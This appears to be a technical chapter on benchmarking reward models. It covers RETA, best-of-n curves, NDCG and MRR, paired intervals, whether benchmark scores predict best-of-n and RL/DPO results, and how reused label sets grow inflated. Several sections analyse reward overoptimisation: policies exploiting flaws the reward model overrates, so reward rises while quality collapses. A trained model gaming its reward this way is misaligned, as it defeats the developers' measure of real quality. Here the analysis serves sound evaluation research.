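Dividing by each prompt's average rating stops easy prompts from raising the score. To test this, Chen and colleagues plotted RETA against perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the reference policy's responses to a prompt are. Scores fell as perplexity rose, but the curves were flatter after the division. This supports normalising when two benchmarks use different prompts. When two candidates are scored on the same prompts, the difference between their scores already cancels each prompt's average.

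The division also changes how much each prompt counts. A gain of one point adds 25% on a prompt with an average rating of 4 but only 12.5% on a prompt averaging 8. If P gains 1 point on only the harder prompt and Q gains 1.5 points on only the easier one, Q has the larger average gain (0.75 points against 0.5), but P has the higher RETA (1.125 against 1.094).

RETA also depends on where the rating scale starts. If the oracle in the five-response example had used a scale from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every rating would be one point lower and RETA would rise from 1.25 to 6.5/5 = 1.30 for the same responses and candidate.

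A more stable alternative is the share of the possible gain:

(candidate's average − pool average)/(oracle's average − pool average)

where the oracle's average comes from letting the oracle make the selection. Wen and colleagues used a similar ratio, the normalised drop ratio, to compare language models trained against a candidate with ones trained against the oracle. For best-of-3 in the example, selecting by the oracle's own ratings would give 7.5, so the candidate achieves (7.1 − 6)/(7.5 − 6), or 73%, of the possible gain. The builder should compute this ratio from averages over all prompts, since dividing prompt by prompt gives wild results where the responses are nearly equal.

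The oracle's average tends to be too high because the oracle picks responses that it overrated by chance. If all the responses to a prompt were equally good but their ratings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, the top-rated quarter would still appear 0.25 points better than average.

Shah and Li's holdout method corrects the oracle's average when the builder has stored several ratings of each response. With ten ratings, the builder selects responses by the mean of nine, scores them by the tenth, and repeats this with each rating held out in turn. The result is exactly unbiased for an oracle that selects on nine ratings if the ratings are independent. Shah and Li prove that no formula using only the ten stored ratings can be exactly unbiased for an oracle that selects on all ten.

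### The original RETA experiment

Chen and colleagues tested RETA on the $199.30 pool described earlier, which has 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. They scored ten reward models. Nine had at most 7 billion parameters, and the other combined three 7-billion-parameter models. "Held-out accuracy" in the table is accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs. The last column gives the share of each model's top 64 responses that GPT-4 preferred to an answer written by GPT-4.

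| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | RETA(1/4) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.64% | 1.0626 | 32.88% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.68% | 1.0608 | 30.61% |
| RMv1-7B | 74.95% | 1.0567 | 30.78% |
| RM5H-7B | 74.32% | 1.0563 | 29.95% |
| RMEns-3x7B | 74.84% | 1.0555 | 30.51% |
| RMv3-7B | 71.46% | 1.0545 | 30.01% |
| RMv2-7B | 74.69% | 1.0541 | 30.45% |
| Ziya-7B | 65.72% | 1.0390 | 27.64% |
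| RAFT-3B | 83.34% | 1.0363 | 27.26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.21% | 1.0322 | 27.09% |
| Oracle (GPT-4) | 100% | 1.1840 | 52.93% |

RAFT-3B had by far the highest held-out accuracy but came ninth on RETA. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data leaked into its training. A more ordinary possibility is that, because its developers trained it specifically for Anthropic's data, it learned to judge the kind of responses found there and not those of Llama 2. In either case, its 83% held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how it would select from Llama 2's output.

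The scores are close together. The best candidate achieved 34% of the oracle's gain and the worst 17.5%, and these shares would be somewhat higher if the oracle's figure weren't inflated. We can estimate the noise from the oracle's top quarter, which is 18.4% above average. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviation within a prompt is about 14.5% of the mean. For two candidates that share half of their selections, the choice of responses alone would then give the difference between their scores a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Differences between prompts add to this.

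Starling-7B leads Deberta-0.3B by 0.18 points, which is too little to rank one above the other. The experiment supports dividing the reward models into seven stronger and three weaker ones, with a gap of 1.5 points between the groups, but it can hardly settle the order within the stronger group.

A second benchmark used 20 two-turn questions from MT-Bench. Ziya-7B came second, and several candidates scored about as well as random selection or worse. Different prompts can change the ranking, but with only 20 questions, some of the change is probably noise.

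Chen and colleagues take the agreement between RETA and the win rate as evidence that RETA works. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.90, against 0.21 for held-out accuracy. But GPT-4 supplied both the ratings and the verdicts in the win rate, and it judged the same 64 responses each time. If GPT-4 overrates a certain style, candidates that select that style will score too high in both columns. Chen and colleagues call the win rate a variant of RETA with a different labelling method. The agreement shows that the ranking changes little when the form of the question changes, but it isn't independent evidence that people would prefer the selected responses.

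### Whether the top pick is unstable

The main argument for RETA over best-of-n comes from comparing the candidates' first and second choices. Chen and colleagues plotted the average rating of the second-best of n responses and found that the curves looked very different from the best-of-n curves. They concluded that a single pick is too unstable to measure reliability.

The two curves have an exact relationship. Removing one response at random from a set of n leaves a set of n − 1. The candidate's favourite survives unless it was the one removed, which happens with probability 1/n, and then the second choice takes its place. If V_n is the best-of-n average and S_n the second-best average, then

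S_n = V_n − n(V_n − V_(n−1))

In the five-response example, S₃ = 7.1 − 3 × (7.1 − 6.8) = 6.2. The second-best curve thus adds no information to the best-of-n curve, and it multiplies each step of that curve by n, including steps caused by noise.

At n = 256, both estimates use one response per prompt. With a standard deviation of 14.5% and 100 prompts, each has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and their difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The ten reward models span only 3 points on RETA(1/4), so noise alone could change their ranking near n = 256. At n = 32, the estimator has the equivalent of about 15 responses per prompt and the standard error is about 0.4 points, so noise would be unlikely to explain a drop of 2 points between n = 8 and n = 32.

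Some declines in accuracy are real. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and checked the answers automatically. They selected responses with OASST-RM-2.1-Pythia-1.4B, which appears to be the reward model that finished last in the RETA table. With all three reference policies, accuracy rose at first and later fell as n grew, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. The stored pool was large enough to show the decline clearly.

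A faulty reward model doesn't always produce such a curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as other possible shapes. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model picked from up to 32 generated images. Across all 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at 32 images, but on prompts with unfamiliar objects it peaked at 20 and had fallen 0.6 points by 32.

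RETA(1/4) looks steadier largely because it tests milder selection. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that best-of-n depends on a reward model only through Q(u), the average true quality of responses at each percentile u of its ranking. RETA without its normaliser depends on the same curve:

best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

top fraction η = (1/η) ∫₁₋η¹ Q(u) du

The top quarter of responses and a best-of-7 pick have the same average percentile, 87.5. With 256 responses, RETA(1/4) averages 64 of them, and the weighting for best-of-7 is equivalent to averaging about 67 equally weighted responses, so the two scores have nearly the same precision at this selection strength. Comparing RETA(1/4) with best-of-256 changes both the metric and the selection strength, so it can't separate their effects.

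A score for the top quarter can miss a failure at the very top. If a candidate's five top-ranked responses out of 256 were each 2 points worse, the average of its top 64 would fall by only 0.16 points, but best-of-256 would fall by 2. Deberta-0.3B ranked second on RETA(1/4) but declined as Chen and colleagues reduced η towards zero. The full RETA curve, which plots the score against η, is therefore more informative than RETA(1/4) alone, although it becomes noisier at small η, just as best-of-n does at large n.

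### Hit rate, NDCG and MRR

Three measures from search engines can also use the stored ratings.

**Hit rate** is the share of the oracle's best responses that appear among the candidate's top picks. It is easy to interpret, but picking a response just outside the oracle's top group counts against the candidate as much as picking a terrible one. Chen and colleagues' figures for the top 64 don't support their claim that hit rate separates the reward models less well than RETA. Starling-7B got 46.0% and Pythia-1.4B got 35.9%, where chance would give 25%, so Starling's gain over chance was 1.9 times Pythia's. The ratio on RETA is also 1.9. Hit rate's rank correlation with the win rate is 0.90, the same as RETA's.

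**Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** scores each prompt 1 if the candidate's favourite is the oracle's best response, 1/2 if it is the second best, 1/3 if it is the third best, and so on, then averages over prompts. Chen and colleagues apply it this way, whereas search engines usually use the rank the system gave the right answer. In the five-response example, the candidate's favourite has the second-highest rating, so the result is 1/2. A few prompts can dominate the average. If an MRR of 0.10 came mostly from ten prompts out of 100 where the candidate picked the oracle's best response, its standard error would be about 0.03. RM5H-7B moved from ninth to second when Chen and colleagues used its second choices instead of its first, but its MRR rose only from 0.051 to 0.094, so chance could explain much of the jump.

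**Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG)** gives credit for placing good responses near the top and divides by the credit for a perfect order. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) writes it as

DCG = Σ (2^rel − 1)/log₂(i + 2)

where i is the position in the predicted order, starting from 0, and rel is higher for items nearer the top of the true order. With five responses, rel runs from 5 for the best to 1 for the worst, and the candidate in the example scores 39.5/45.6 = 0.86. This version doesn't suit deep pools. Each step down the true order roughly halves an item's value, so with 256 responses the score depends almost entirely on where the candidate placed the oracle's few favourites.

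Chen and colleagues appear to use a simpler NDCG that scores only the candidate's favourite, as 1/log₂(1 + its rank in the oracle's order). The oracle's second choice should then score 0.63, with an MRR of 0.5, but the paper reports 0.797 and 0.725. Both figures fit if the two top-rated responses tied on 45 of the 100 prompts. In that case, even averaging ten GPT-4 ratings often failed to identify a single best response, which makes measures based on exact rank less meaningful.

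In their experiment with corrupted reward models, Wen and colleagues measured how well such measures correlated with the loss from optimising against a candidate, using five responses per prompt. For best-of-n, the correlations were 0.656 for ranking accuracy, 0.666 for best-of-5, 0.655 for NDCG and 0.650 for MRR, each with an uncertainty of 0.015 or more. For reinforcement learning, they ranged from 0.658 to 0.675. The choice among these measures therefore hardly matters with small pools. Expected calibration error, which checks whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had much lower correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning.

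### Matching the score to the use

| What the developer plans to do | Score to report |
|---|---|
| Show users the best of n responses | Best-of-n at that n |
| Fine-tune on the best fraction η | Mean rating of the top η |
| Remove the worst tenth | Mean rating of the other nine tenths |
| Find one of several correct answers | Share of prompts on which the top pick is correct |
| Compare candidates from pairwise labels only | Ranking accuracy |
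| Run reinforcement learning | The whole best-of-n curve, plus a test outside the stored pool |

RETA is best suited to fine-tuning on a top fraction of responses, because it averages exactly the responses the developer would keep. Some methods also use the size of the scores, not just their order. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) accepts a response with score r with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the remaining responses and β controls how strict the selection is. Two reward models that rank the responses identically can therefore select different ones, so the builder has to simulate the actual rule on the stored pool.

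A developer who hasn't settled on n will learn more from a few points on the curve than from one number. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports the highest point, the end point and a loss for each curve. A large gap between the highest point and the end point is a warning that the curve falls at larger n, though noise tends to inflate the highest point.

None of these scores replaces testing the reward model in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues left the relationship between RETA and training results to future work. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on other models' responses may mislead, because training uses the reward model only on what the current policy writes. The same objection applies to RETA. Changing the score's weights can help. For example, harm-aware accuracy, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), weights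 mistakes by their likely harm to training. But reweighting can't add responses that the pool lacks.

### Putting an interval on the difference

To compare P with Q, the builder subtracts Q's result from P's on each prompt. If the k differences have a mean d and a standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

d ± 1.96 × s/√k

This works for best-of-n, RETA and ranking accuracy, as long as each candidate has one number per prompt. If several prompts are translations or paraphrases of one question, the builder should first average each candidate's numbers across them, using weights fixed in advance, and treat the group as one unit.

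Miller recommends publishing the difference with its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two models' results. Readers who have only the separate standard errors and the correlation can recover the paired one:

SE(P − Q) = √(SE_P² + SE_Q² − 2 × SE_P × SE_Q × correlation)

Suppose P leads by 0.15 rating points, each candidate's average has a standard error of 0.10, and their results correlate at 0.8. The paired standard error is 0.063, so the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27. Ignoring the pairing would give an interval from −0.13 to 0.43, which includes zero. For the same reason, overlapping error bars on a chart of separate scores don't show that two candidates are tied. The software library *evalci* (2026) does paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

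There is no simple standard-error formula for quantities such as the n at which a curve peaks or the n at which P overtakes Q. A bootstrap can supply the interval by drawing k prompts with replacement, recomputing both candidates' curves on that same draw, and repeating this a few thousand times. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* uses this method to find how large n must be for best-of-n to match a model trained with reinforcement learning. When more than 2.5% of the draws show no match by n = 32, it reports the upper end of the interval as "> 32". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

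Comparing many candidates or many values of n increases the risk of a false finding. Ten equally good candidates form 45 pairs, so tests at the 5% level would report about two false differences on average. A builder who picks the best n from an estimated curve faces a similar problem. For each n, Schweisthal and colleagues compute a lower bound on the improvement over a single response, and the bounds hold for all tested values of n at once. They choose the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. In their tests, this led to fewer harmful choices than picking the highest point on the curve.

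## Testing whether the benchmark predicts performance in use

A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that the score predicts how well the reward model will select responses or train a language model. Testing this assumption takes four steps.

1. Score several reward models on the benchmark.
2. Use each of them for the intended purpose, keeping the language model, prompts and settings the same.
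3. Measure the quality of the resulting outputs, called downstream performance, with human votes, automatic checks or a model judge.
4. Correlate the benchmark scores with the downstream results.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only the order of the reward models. If m reward models take part and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6Σd²/[m(m² − 1)]

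When benchmark scores are correlated with performance in use, the sample size is the number of reward models. Labelling more pairs makes each benchmark score more precise but doesn't add a data point. Six reward models can be ranked in 720 ways, and two unrelated rankings have a rank correlation of at least 0.89, positive or negative, 3.3% of the time. They reach the next lower possible value, 0.83, 5.8% of the time, so a result with six models must be about 0.89 or higher to be significant at the 5% level. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change the correlation by up to 0.29. If the observed Pearson correlation is 0.8, it takes about 26 reward models for the whole 95% interval to be above 0.6.

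### Predicting best-of-n results

Malik and colleagues ran the largest experiment. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. Each of 113 reward models selected the response it rated highest for each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of their selected responses on the seven tests.

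If the 113 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models were the team's own variations on a few base models and two sets of training data.

A correlation over a wide range of models also overstates how well a benchmark distinguishes between the best ones. Suppose a developer considers only reward models whose benchmark scores are half as spread out as those of the full set. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation drops from 0.87 to 0.66. With a quarter of the spread, it drops to 0.40.

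Huang and colleagues ranked ten reward models by their LegalRewardBench scores and by how well they chose the best of four answers from Qwen3-4B. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.976, differing only by two swaps between neighbours. Chance can't explain this agreement, but the best-of-four test used just 50 questions from each of two legal benchmarks, and some neighbouring models' results differed by less than 0.2 points. With different questions, the rankings would probably differ more. LegalRewardBench also takes some questions from existing legal benchmarks, so its questions may overlap with the test's.

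Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, came ninth of the ten. The answers it picked scored 51.3 on average, against 51.0 for a single answer and 54.3 for those picked by Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark that predicts best-of-n performance well on general prompts can therefore predict it poorly in a specialised field.

The results for *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants, are much weaker. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results from a language model with half a billion parameters. The comparison covered only six reward models, and unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this high 33% of the time. The team calls the rankings statistically robust because it measured each model's accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain. Using that many pairs makes the accuracy figures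 precise, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from correlating only six models.

The same team also reports an NDCG of 0.92 for the six models. This mainly means that the benchmark's top model was also the best in use, because any order that puts the best model second or lower would score below 0.88. A random order would put the best model first one time in six and would average about 0.7 on this measure.

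### Predicting the results of training

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* compared 12 metrics across 12 domains to find which predict the results of training. Seven of the metrics use PPE's human votes and five use its checked answers. To measure downstream performance, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored all the responses. For each prompt, the researchers paired each reward model's highest-scoring response with another chosen at random.

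This gave nine sets of training data, one per reward model. The researchers used each set to train a copy of the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. They then put the nine copies and three unaltered models on Chatbot Arena, hid their names until after each vote, and collected 12,190 votes.

The nine trained copies scored between 1,172 and 1,216 on the Arena's scale, and the original scored 1,178. With these scores, the best copy would beat the original in about 55% of votes. Four copies scored slightly below the original, even though the researchers had chosen reward models that did well on the first RewardBench. Across the nine copies, the reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the copies' Arena scores.

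Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcome best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Metrics of how well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in PPE had almost no correlation with the outcome. A reward model can get the chatbots' average order right despite many errors on individual prompts, but DPO learns from individual comparisons.

With nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also picked the best of many metrics. If 20 unrelated metrics had no predictive value, the best of them would still typically reach about 0.6 with nine models. The result can also depend heavily on a single model. Calculations from the paper's rounded figures give a correlation of 0.60 between mean accuracy on the checked answers and the Arena scores, but only 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both. Noise in the votes matters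 much less, since it would only lower a perfect correlation to about 0.96.

Both the benchmark's labels and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena, so some of the correlation may reflect Arena users' taste for certain styles. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with metrics based on human votes fell slightly, but the correlations with metrics based on checked answers stayed the same.

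This use of DPO is more like best-of-16 than reinforcement learning. All the training responses came from the original language model, and the reward models never scored anything that the trained copies wrote, so training could not find new kinds of responses that the reward models overrate.

Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before this training. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the one trained with DPO on the same preference data, which scored 60.3. The benchmark could therefore be used to identify poor reward models, but not to rank the decent ones.

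The match between the reward model and the policy made a larger difference. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not predict it either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a reward model from their own base model, using the recipe of a high-scoring one.

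The plateau may be partly due to the team reporting the best checkpoint over a range of settings, so that a run that improves and then collapses is scored at its peak. That score is useful to a developer who can stop training at the right moment, but it doesn't show which reward models would have degraded the policy if training had continued.

*Personalized RewardBench* also runs a PPO test on the six reward models from its best-of-16 test. The Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results was 0.37, and unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least that high 25% of the time. For two rival benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.14. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking can change the correlation by up to 0.29, so the experiment doesn't establish that the new benchmark predicts training results better than its rivals.

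### Similar accuracy, different policies

In Wen and colleagues' experiment with corrupted reward models, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.66 with results. It therefore explained less than half of the variation, so reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. Accuracy predicted reinforcement learning results about as well as best-of-n results. This differs from the RewardBench 2 study, probably because the shared base model removed the mismatches that hurt PPO there.

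Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of trained policies. Overoptimisation means a policy's reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Benchmarks predicted it better when the good and bad responses differed in little besides correctness, when each prompt had several comparisons, and when the responses came from a variety of models. But a benchmark that tracked overoptimisation very closely could predict some downstream results less well, so Kim and colleagues advise against making overoptimisation the only target.

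In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of overoptimisation that accuracy failed to predict. They compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each one to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed in quality while the one trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving.

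Lai and colleagues trace this difference to the reasons the reward models gave. A generative reward model can choose the right response for a bad reason, such as its bullet points, and a policy trained on those verdicts may learn to write more bullet points. To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label and judge whether each reward model's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an explanation that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

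The team's F-Score is the share of pairs on which a reward model gives both the right verdict and a matching explanation. On HelpSteer3, the F-Score had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with downstream performance, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

The published averages are consistent with an analysis of seven reward models in which the policy trained against RRM-32B barely improved, from 53.9 to about 54.8. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.90 for the F-Score and 0.81 for accuracy, so this one failed run accounts for most of the difference between the two metrics. Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy would also have selected the best of the seven. The serious error in the accuracy ranking was placing RRM-32B third, while the F-Score placed it last.

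A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that explanations matter. Lai and colleagues trained some reward models to give only the right verdict, and others to give a matching explanation as well. Policies trained against the second kind averaged 59.7 versus 57.6 when the reward models had 8 billion parameters, and 61.7 versus 59.4 when they had 14 billion.

The F-Score depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. When it judged its own explanations on RewardBench 2, only 1.7% of its correct verdicts had explanations that didn't match the references, the lowest rate of any model. The score may partly measure how closely a reward model's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

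The last column of the table gives the smallest correlation that would be significant at the 5% level with the same number of reward models.

| Study | Use | Reward models | Correlation | Smallest significant value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 (Pearson) | 0.19 |
| Huang and colleagues | best-of-4 | 10 | 0.98 (Spearman) | 0.65 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (Spearman) | 0.89 |
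| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (Spearman) | 0.89 |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, human votes | DPO | 9 | 0.77 (Pearson) | 0.67 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 (Pearson) | 0.76 |
| Lai and colleagues, F-Score | reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 (Pearson) | 0.76 |

### How training reaches responses outside the pool

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a response by n at most, because the response has to turn up among the n draws. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If training includes a KL penalty with weight β, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

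π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and r(y) is the reward model's score for response y.

Suppose all responses score equally except for one in 100,000, which contains a flaw that raises its score by 0.5. With β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs, the formula multiplies the odds of the flaw by exp(10), or about 22,000. The flaw would then appear in 18% of the trained policy's responses, compared with about 0.06% of the responses selected by best-of-64.

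A pool with 256 responses to each of 100 prompts would have a 77% chance of containing no example of the flaw. Even if one appeared, it would hardly change the reward model's accuracy. The stored labels would therefore correctly predict best-of-64 performance but not the failure in training.

Real training runs usually stop before they reach the policy in the formula, and the outcome depends strongly on the settings. For example, doubling β to 0.1 would reduce the share of flawed responses from 18% to 0.15%. A benchmark's builder doesn't know which setting a developer will choose, so no single score from the pool can predict the result for every setting.

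### Errors that hurt, errors that don't and errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues) examines what a reward model's different mistakes do during policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In the paper's simplest case, training pushes a response up or down in proportion to

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

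The effect of an error therefore depends on how often the policy writes the response and how good its responses are on average. The paper classifies errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

| Error by the reward model | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a bad response above the best one | Harmful | The policy can end up writing the bad response |
| Gives a middling score to a bad response that the policy writes more often than the best one | Harmful | Training can stall on the bad response |
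| Gives a wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Benign | The response doesn't gain probability, which matters only if it was the best one |
| Gives a wrong score to a response the policy almost never writes | Benign | The response has little influence on training |
| Gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one | Beneficial | Training moves past the mediocre response to the best one |

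A numerical example illustrates the last case. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the bad ones have −1. The policy writes them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. With correct scores, the push towards a response is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. Training favours the mediocre response because the policy already writes it often. As the average approaches 0.8, little push remains towards the best response.

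If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average becomes −0.98, and the pushes are 0.020 for the best response and −0.004 for the mediocre one. The policy then shifts directly towards the best response. The researchers prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The advantage can disappear when the two responses are similar, because learning one helps the policy learn the other.

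They also observed this effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both.

The proofs cover a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exactly calculated updates. The result for rare responses also depends on the length of training, because the initial probability below which an error is guaranteed to be harmless shrinks exponentially as training continues. This is consistent with the flaw in the previous example, which is rare enough to have little effect in a short run but could dominate a long one.

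### Harm-aware accuracy and its limits

A builder rarely knows the true reward of every response and so can't sort all errors into these categories. Harm-aware accuracy handles the easiest case to recognise. It does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores all the rejected responses below the average score it gives the policy's own responses.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 to the preferred response and 0.5 to the rejected one. If the policy's own responses to that prompt average 0.9, training will probably not favour the rejected response, and the metric counts the pair as correct. If they average 0.3, the metric counts the pair as an error. The same reward model and stored label can therefore give different results for different policies.

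The researchers tested the metric with 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model three times against each reward model, for a total of 156 runs. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. It also led to lower regret, which is the share of the best available improvement that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

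Even so, the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant. The main evidence for the metric is that results were similar across several policies, datasets and ways of measuring quality, but these aren't independent tests because they reuse many of the same reward models.

The correlations were weak even though the main experiment made prediction relatively easy. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true rewards both for the accuracy labels and for measuring the trained policies. The team also measured accuracy and policy performance on the prompts used in training. Disagreement between human labellers or a change of topic therefore can't explain the poor predictions. The interaction between the reward model, the policy and the training method must matter in some way that neither version of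 accuracy measures.

The researchers also tried giving less weight to pairs whose responses the policy was unlikely to write. This didn't help consistently, so such pairs are probably not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts poorly.

### Corrections with and without new labels

Some of these improvements need only the stored labels, while others need text from the policy, further judgments or a full training run.

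| Check | What it needs besides the stored labels |
|---|---|
| Score on the weakest category of prompts | Nothing |
| Best-of-n curve | Nothing, if the pool is deep enough |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Responses from the policy, scored by the candidate |
| Weighting pairs by how likely the policy is to write them | The policy's probability for each stored response |
| Spread of the candidate's scores | Responses from the policy, scored by the candidate |
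| F-Score | One reference explanation per pair, and a judge's verdict on each candidate's explanations |
| Quality after training | A training run and fresh labels for its responses |

The weakest-category score is based on the idea that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 when the score emphasised each reward model's weaker categories. With nine models, the difference from 0.77 could easily be chance, but the score takes no extra work to report and can expose a weakness that an average hides.

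Harm-aware accuracy needs no new oracle labels, because it uses only the candidate's own scores for the policy's responses. It also did better than ordinary accuracy with RewardBench 2's labels, so a developer can apply it to an existing benchmark. The developer can also use the same responses to measure how much the candidate's scores vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that training is slow when a reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly.

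The F-Score allows less reuse than stored labels but more than fresh ones. A builder can store the reference explanations, but a judge has to read the explanations each new candidate writes. The F-Score also works only for reward models that explain their verdicts. A developer could limit the cost by checking a random sample of pairs for the few candidates still under consideration.

For best-of-n, a developer can reasonably choose a reward model from benchmark scores alone if the benchmark's prompts and responses resemble those in use. For reinforcement learning, I think the scores are better suited to removing weak candidates. The developer can then rule out candidates that don't match the policy's base model or training prompts, and train a small policy against each of the two or three that remain. The oracle should judge responses from several points in each run, because judging only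 the best checkpoint can miss a later collapse.

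## How a reused label set becomes less informative

A benchmark that predicts performance well when it appears can predict it badly two years later, even though none of its labels has changed. Scores become too high because developers pick the reward models that happen to score well on the benchmark, and because its prompts leak into training data. As the top models approach the highest score the labels allow, the differences between good candidates shrink. Language models also stop writing the kind of responses that the pool contains, which can make scores too high or too low.

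### Picking winners on the test set

A reward model that is truly right on 80% of pairs will rarely score exactly 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs. Its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 points. Suppose a developer trains 50 such models and keeps the one that scores highest on the benchmark. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 2.25 standard errors above 80%, or about 82.8%. The chosen model's expected score on new pairs is still 80%.

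In practice the errors are correlated, because every candidate faces the same pairs, and an error that all of them share doesn't help anyone win. If ρ is the correlation between candidates' errors, σ the standard error and c the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, the winner's score is too high by

c × σ × √(1 − ρ)

| Candidates tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
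| 10 | 1.9 points | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The correlation is probably high among public reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten open models from the RewardBench leaderboard of September 2025, and all ten started from a version of Gemma 2 or Llama 3. Their training data also overlap. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that INF Tech's 70-billion-parameter model, which has a reported RewardBench score of 95.0%, shares training-data lineage with an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork.

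Real differences between candidates also reduce the inflation, because more of the winner's lead then comes from higher true accuracy. If the 50 candidates' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score would be only about 1.1 points too high, even with independent errors.

Much of this selection happens before a model reaches a leaderboard. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight loss functions (formulas that training minimises) by their RewardBench scores. The standard Bradley–Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8%, and four others were within half a point. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the experiment gives little evidence about which of these five is best. Benchmark builders also do some selection. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran each generative model with two kinds of prompt and reported the better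 result.

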